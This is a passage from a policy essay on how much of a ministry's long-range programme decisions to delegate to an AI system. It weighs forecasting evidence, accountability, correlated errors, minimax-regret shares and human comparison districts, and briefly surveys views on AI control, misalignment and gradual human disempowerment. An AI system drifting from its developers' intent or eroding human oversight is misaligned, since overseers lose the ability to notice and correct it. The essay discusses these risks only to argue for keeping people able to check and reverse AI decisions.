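Long-range forecasting skill may exist for some slow-moving topics, but the ministry has no evidence that its staff have it. Kahneman and Klein go too far in concluding from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that Tetlock's 2005 study had no data on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile. In their own 25-year study, specialists did have an edge on nuclear weapons, but only 4 of them took part in the first round and 11 in the second, so the size of that edge is uncertain.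 At an Edge master class in 2015, Tetlock said that on five-year questions it was very hard for anyone to do much better than chance.

Tetlock's experts were also predicting events, which is easier to score than choosing policies. *Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of President Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan. Sixty years later, people still disagreed about whether he was right. They disagreed about the counterfactual outcome (how soon Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration blast), the criterion (how to weigh American and Japanese lives) and the quality of the decision (whether Truman had heard enough opinions first).

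All this weakens the case for preferring the staff, but it doesn't show that the AI system is better. The system learned partly from what officials and researchers wrote about programmes whose effects nobody could measure, so it has had no better feedback than they have.

The argument then turns into a dispute about who has to prove their case. Neither side can, so choosing who must do so settles the matter before anyone looks at the evidence. The staff will keep the work indefinitely if the ministry demands proof from whoever wants a change, and will lose it if they have to prove their own worth.

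### Can someone correct the mistake?

A sceptic can answer that human decisions come with safeguards. Parliament can question the minister, voters can remove her, and her successor can cancel the programme. These safeguards are valuable because they work even when her staff were wrong.

Accountability works best when somebody notices a mistake in time. Patients complain within weeks if a ministry closes the wrong hospital, but if it chooses the wrong prevention programme, there may be nothing to notice for ten years, and by then the officials will have moved on. Baron and Hershey found that people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, so voters may also punish a minister for bad luck. Accountability is therefore a weaker reason to leave a decision to humans when its harm would take ten years to show than when it would show quickly.

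Some accountability can also remain after delegation. The minister can still be responsible for whatever the AI system decides in her name. Her office can keep the exact material the system received and rerun the case with one fact changed, which it can't do with an official's memory of a meeting.

But delegation can make mistakes less varied. Suppose 200 district officials each have an independent 20 per cent chance of making a harmful choice. They will make about 40 harmful choices, and rarely more than about 50. If one AI system decides for all 200 districts instead, and has a 15 per cent chance of holding a mistaken belief that leads to the harmful choice everywhere, the expected number of harmful choices falls to 30. But there is a 15 per cent chance of 200 harmful choices at once, and no district will have chosen differently to provide a comparison that could reveal the mistake. The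 contrast would be smaller in practice, because real officials are influenced by the same fashions and training.

### Positions on human control

The case for wider delegation is clearest where results have been recorded. Kahneman and Klein recommend that algorithms replace loan officers, and report that this has made loan decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, they say, tend to favour replacing informal judgment with algorithms whenever possible. When an organisation struggles to introduce a formal method, Kahneman usually sees the difficulty as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt the method. Both want people to supervise the algorithms, though they warn that supervisors become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

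In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should keep control of AI systems without approving every decision. They expect that if a person has to approve everything, either the approval will become a formality or less careful competitors will win. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and automatic shutdowns. They would also limit each system's access to what its task requires and make its actions reversible where possible.

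These controls are good at preventing accidents but less useful against poor strategic judgment, because an audit checks how well a system meets its stated goals, and in open-ended work the goals are part of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give a system consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones. That is sensible for loans or software, but for a ten-year programme the ministry would again have to rely on the doubtful second premise, that success on small tasks carries over to large ones.

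They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The near-tie between professionals and bots on Metaculus in 2026 is compatible with this, but it doesn't show that the bots will stop improving. If the same limit applies to strategy, delegation would save the ministry time and money but hardly improve its choices.

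The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control can make up for misalignment, where a system does not really pursue what its developers or users intend. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that people can control advanced AI without technical breakthroughs.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and other important systems as organisations adopt AI step by step, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. They think this could, in the worst case, end in an existential catastrophe, and they call for limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening that of people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress.

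Kulveit and colleagues' concern about delegation would remain even if AI were proven to make better decisions. Every ministry might improve its own results by delegating a little more, until too few people understood the work well enough to object to its direction. Comparing decisions one by one can't reveal this problem.

### Choosing a share when only a range is known

The ministry can delegate some decisions to the AI and leave the rest to its staff. Suppose it makes a similar decision in each of 200 districts. It knows only that delegating all 200 would change the total result by between −30 and +10 units, compared with leaving them all to the staff.

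A minister who looks only at the worst case will delegate nothing, because that rules out any loss. A minister who goes by the average result will delegate either all 200 districts or none. If the only possible results are −30 and +10, delegating is better on average when the chance of +10 is above 75 per cent. She would therefore delegate every district at 78.5 per cent and none at 64 per cent, even though the two figures differ only because of her guess about the second premise.

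The economist Charles Manski has studied a different rule for such cases, called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the result you get and the best result you could have got had you known the truth. Suppose the ministry delegates a share δ of districts. If full delegation would have gained 10, the ministry misses the gain in the districts it kept, so its regret is 10(1 − δ). If full delegation would have lost 30, its regret is 30δ.

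| Share delegated | Regret if the AI system is better (+10) | Regret if it is worse (−30) | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 per cent | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Delegating more reduces the first kind of regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

10(1 − δ) = 30δ

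This gives δ = 0.25. The ministry should delegate 50 of the 200 districts, and its regret is then at most 7.5 for any true value in the range. In general, if full delegation could lose at most a or gain at most b, the share to delegate is b/(a + b) and the regret is at most ab/(a + b).

The rule works only for decisions that the ministry can divide. The ministry can let the AI system decide in 50 districts, but it can't adopt a quarter of a national programme. For a national programme, it could draw lots, with a one in four chance of following the AI system. If the system is worse, the regret would average 7.5 over many such draws, but it would be either 0 or 30 in a single draw. The ministry must also choose the 50 districts at random, because the range may not apply if the staff keep the cases they find easiest.

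Repetition lets the ministry revise the share it delegates. If the first results narrowed the range to between −10 and +10, the rule would set the share at half. For programmes whose results take ten years, the range may not change for a decade.

The rule also requires a shared measure of value. Suppose one party measures value in lives saved and has the range of −30 to +10, while another cares most about the health gap and has a range of −10 to +30. Under the rule, the first should delegate 25 per cent and the second 75 per cent. Both have applied the rule correctly, so it can't settle which of them is right.

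The share to delegate also depends on who sets the range. If a sceptic persuades the ministry that full delegation could lose 90 instead of 30, the share falls to 10 per cent. The ministry should therefore ask for evidence for both ends of the range. Neither end includes the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Keeping a human comparison group

Even if the AI system turns out to be better, leaving some randomly chosen districts to staff would give the ministry a current human baseline. Suppose it instead delegates every district, and strokes fall by 8 per cent over the next three years while a new drug comes into use. Nobody could say how much the AI system contributed. Records of the staff's earlier decisions wouldn't help, because they predate the drug.

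The staff in these districts should decide without seeing the AI system's recommendation, or the ministry will be comparing the system with people who follow its advice. Making these decisions themselves would also keep the staff in practice, so the ministry could take the work back if it had to.

Leaving some districts to the staff does harm if the AI system makes better decisions. Suppose the results of each year's decisions are visible within the year, and the AI system's choices prevent 10 more strokes per district each year than the staff's. If the staff keep 20 of the 200 districts, 200 people a year have strokes that the AI system's choices would have prevented.

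With a small group of human districts, the ministry would also be slow to notice if the AI system became worse than the staff. Suppose an update makes it worse by 10 strokes per district a year, and results vary between districts with a standard deviation of 30 strokes. With 20 human districts, the ministry would need about four years of data for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference. By then, the other 180 districts would have had 7,200 more strokes than under the staff. With 100 human districts, the ministry would need about a year and a half of data. But as long as the AI system is better, keeping that many districts under the staff results in 1,000 avoidable strokes a year.

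The better the evidence for the AI system, the harder it is to justify withholding it from the people in the human districts. The ministry could reduce the number of human districts as the evidence grows, but it would then take longer to notice a decline. Gardner and Tetlock, who recommend many small experiments because prediction is so unreliable, would like the advocates of each policy to write down in advance which results would show that they were wrong. Similarly, the ministry could agree before drawing the first lot which results would lead it to enlarge or shrink the AI system's share.

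A single national programme has no districts to divide, but the ministry could still have its staff write their own recommendation before they see the AI system's. This takes some of their time, but it keeps them able to do the work. It also shows the minister where the staff and the system disagree, though not which is right.
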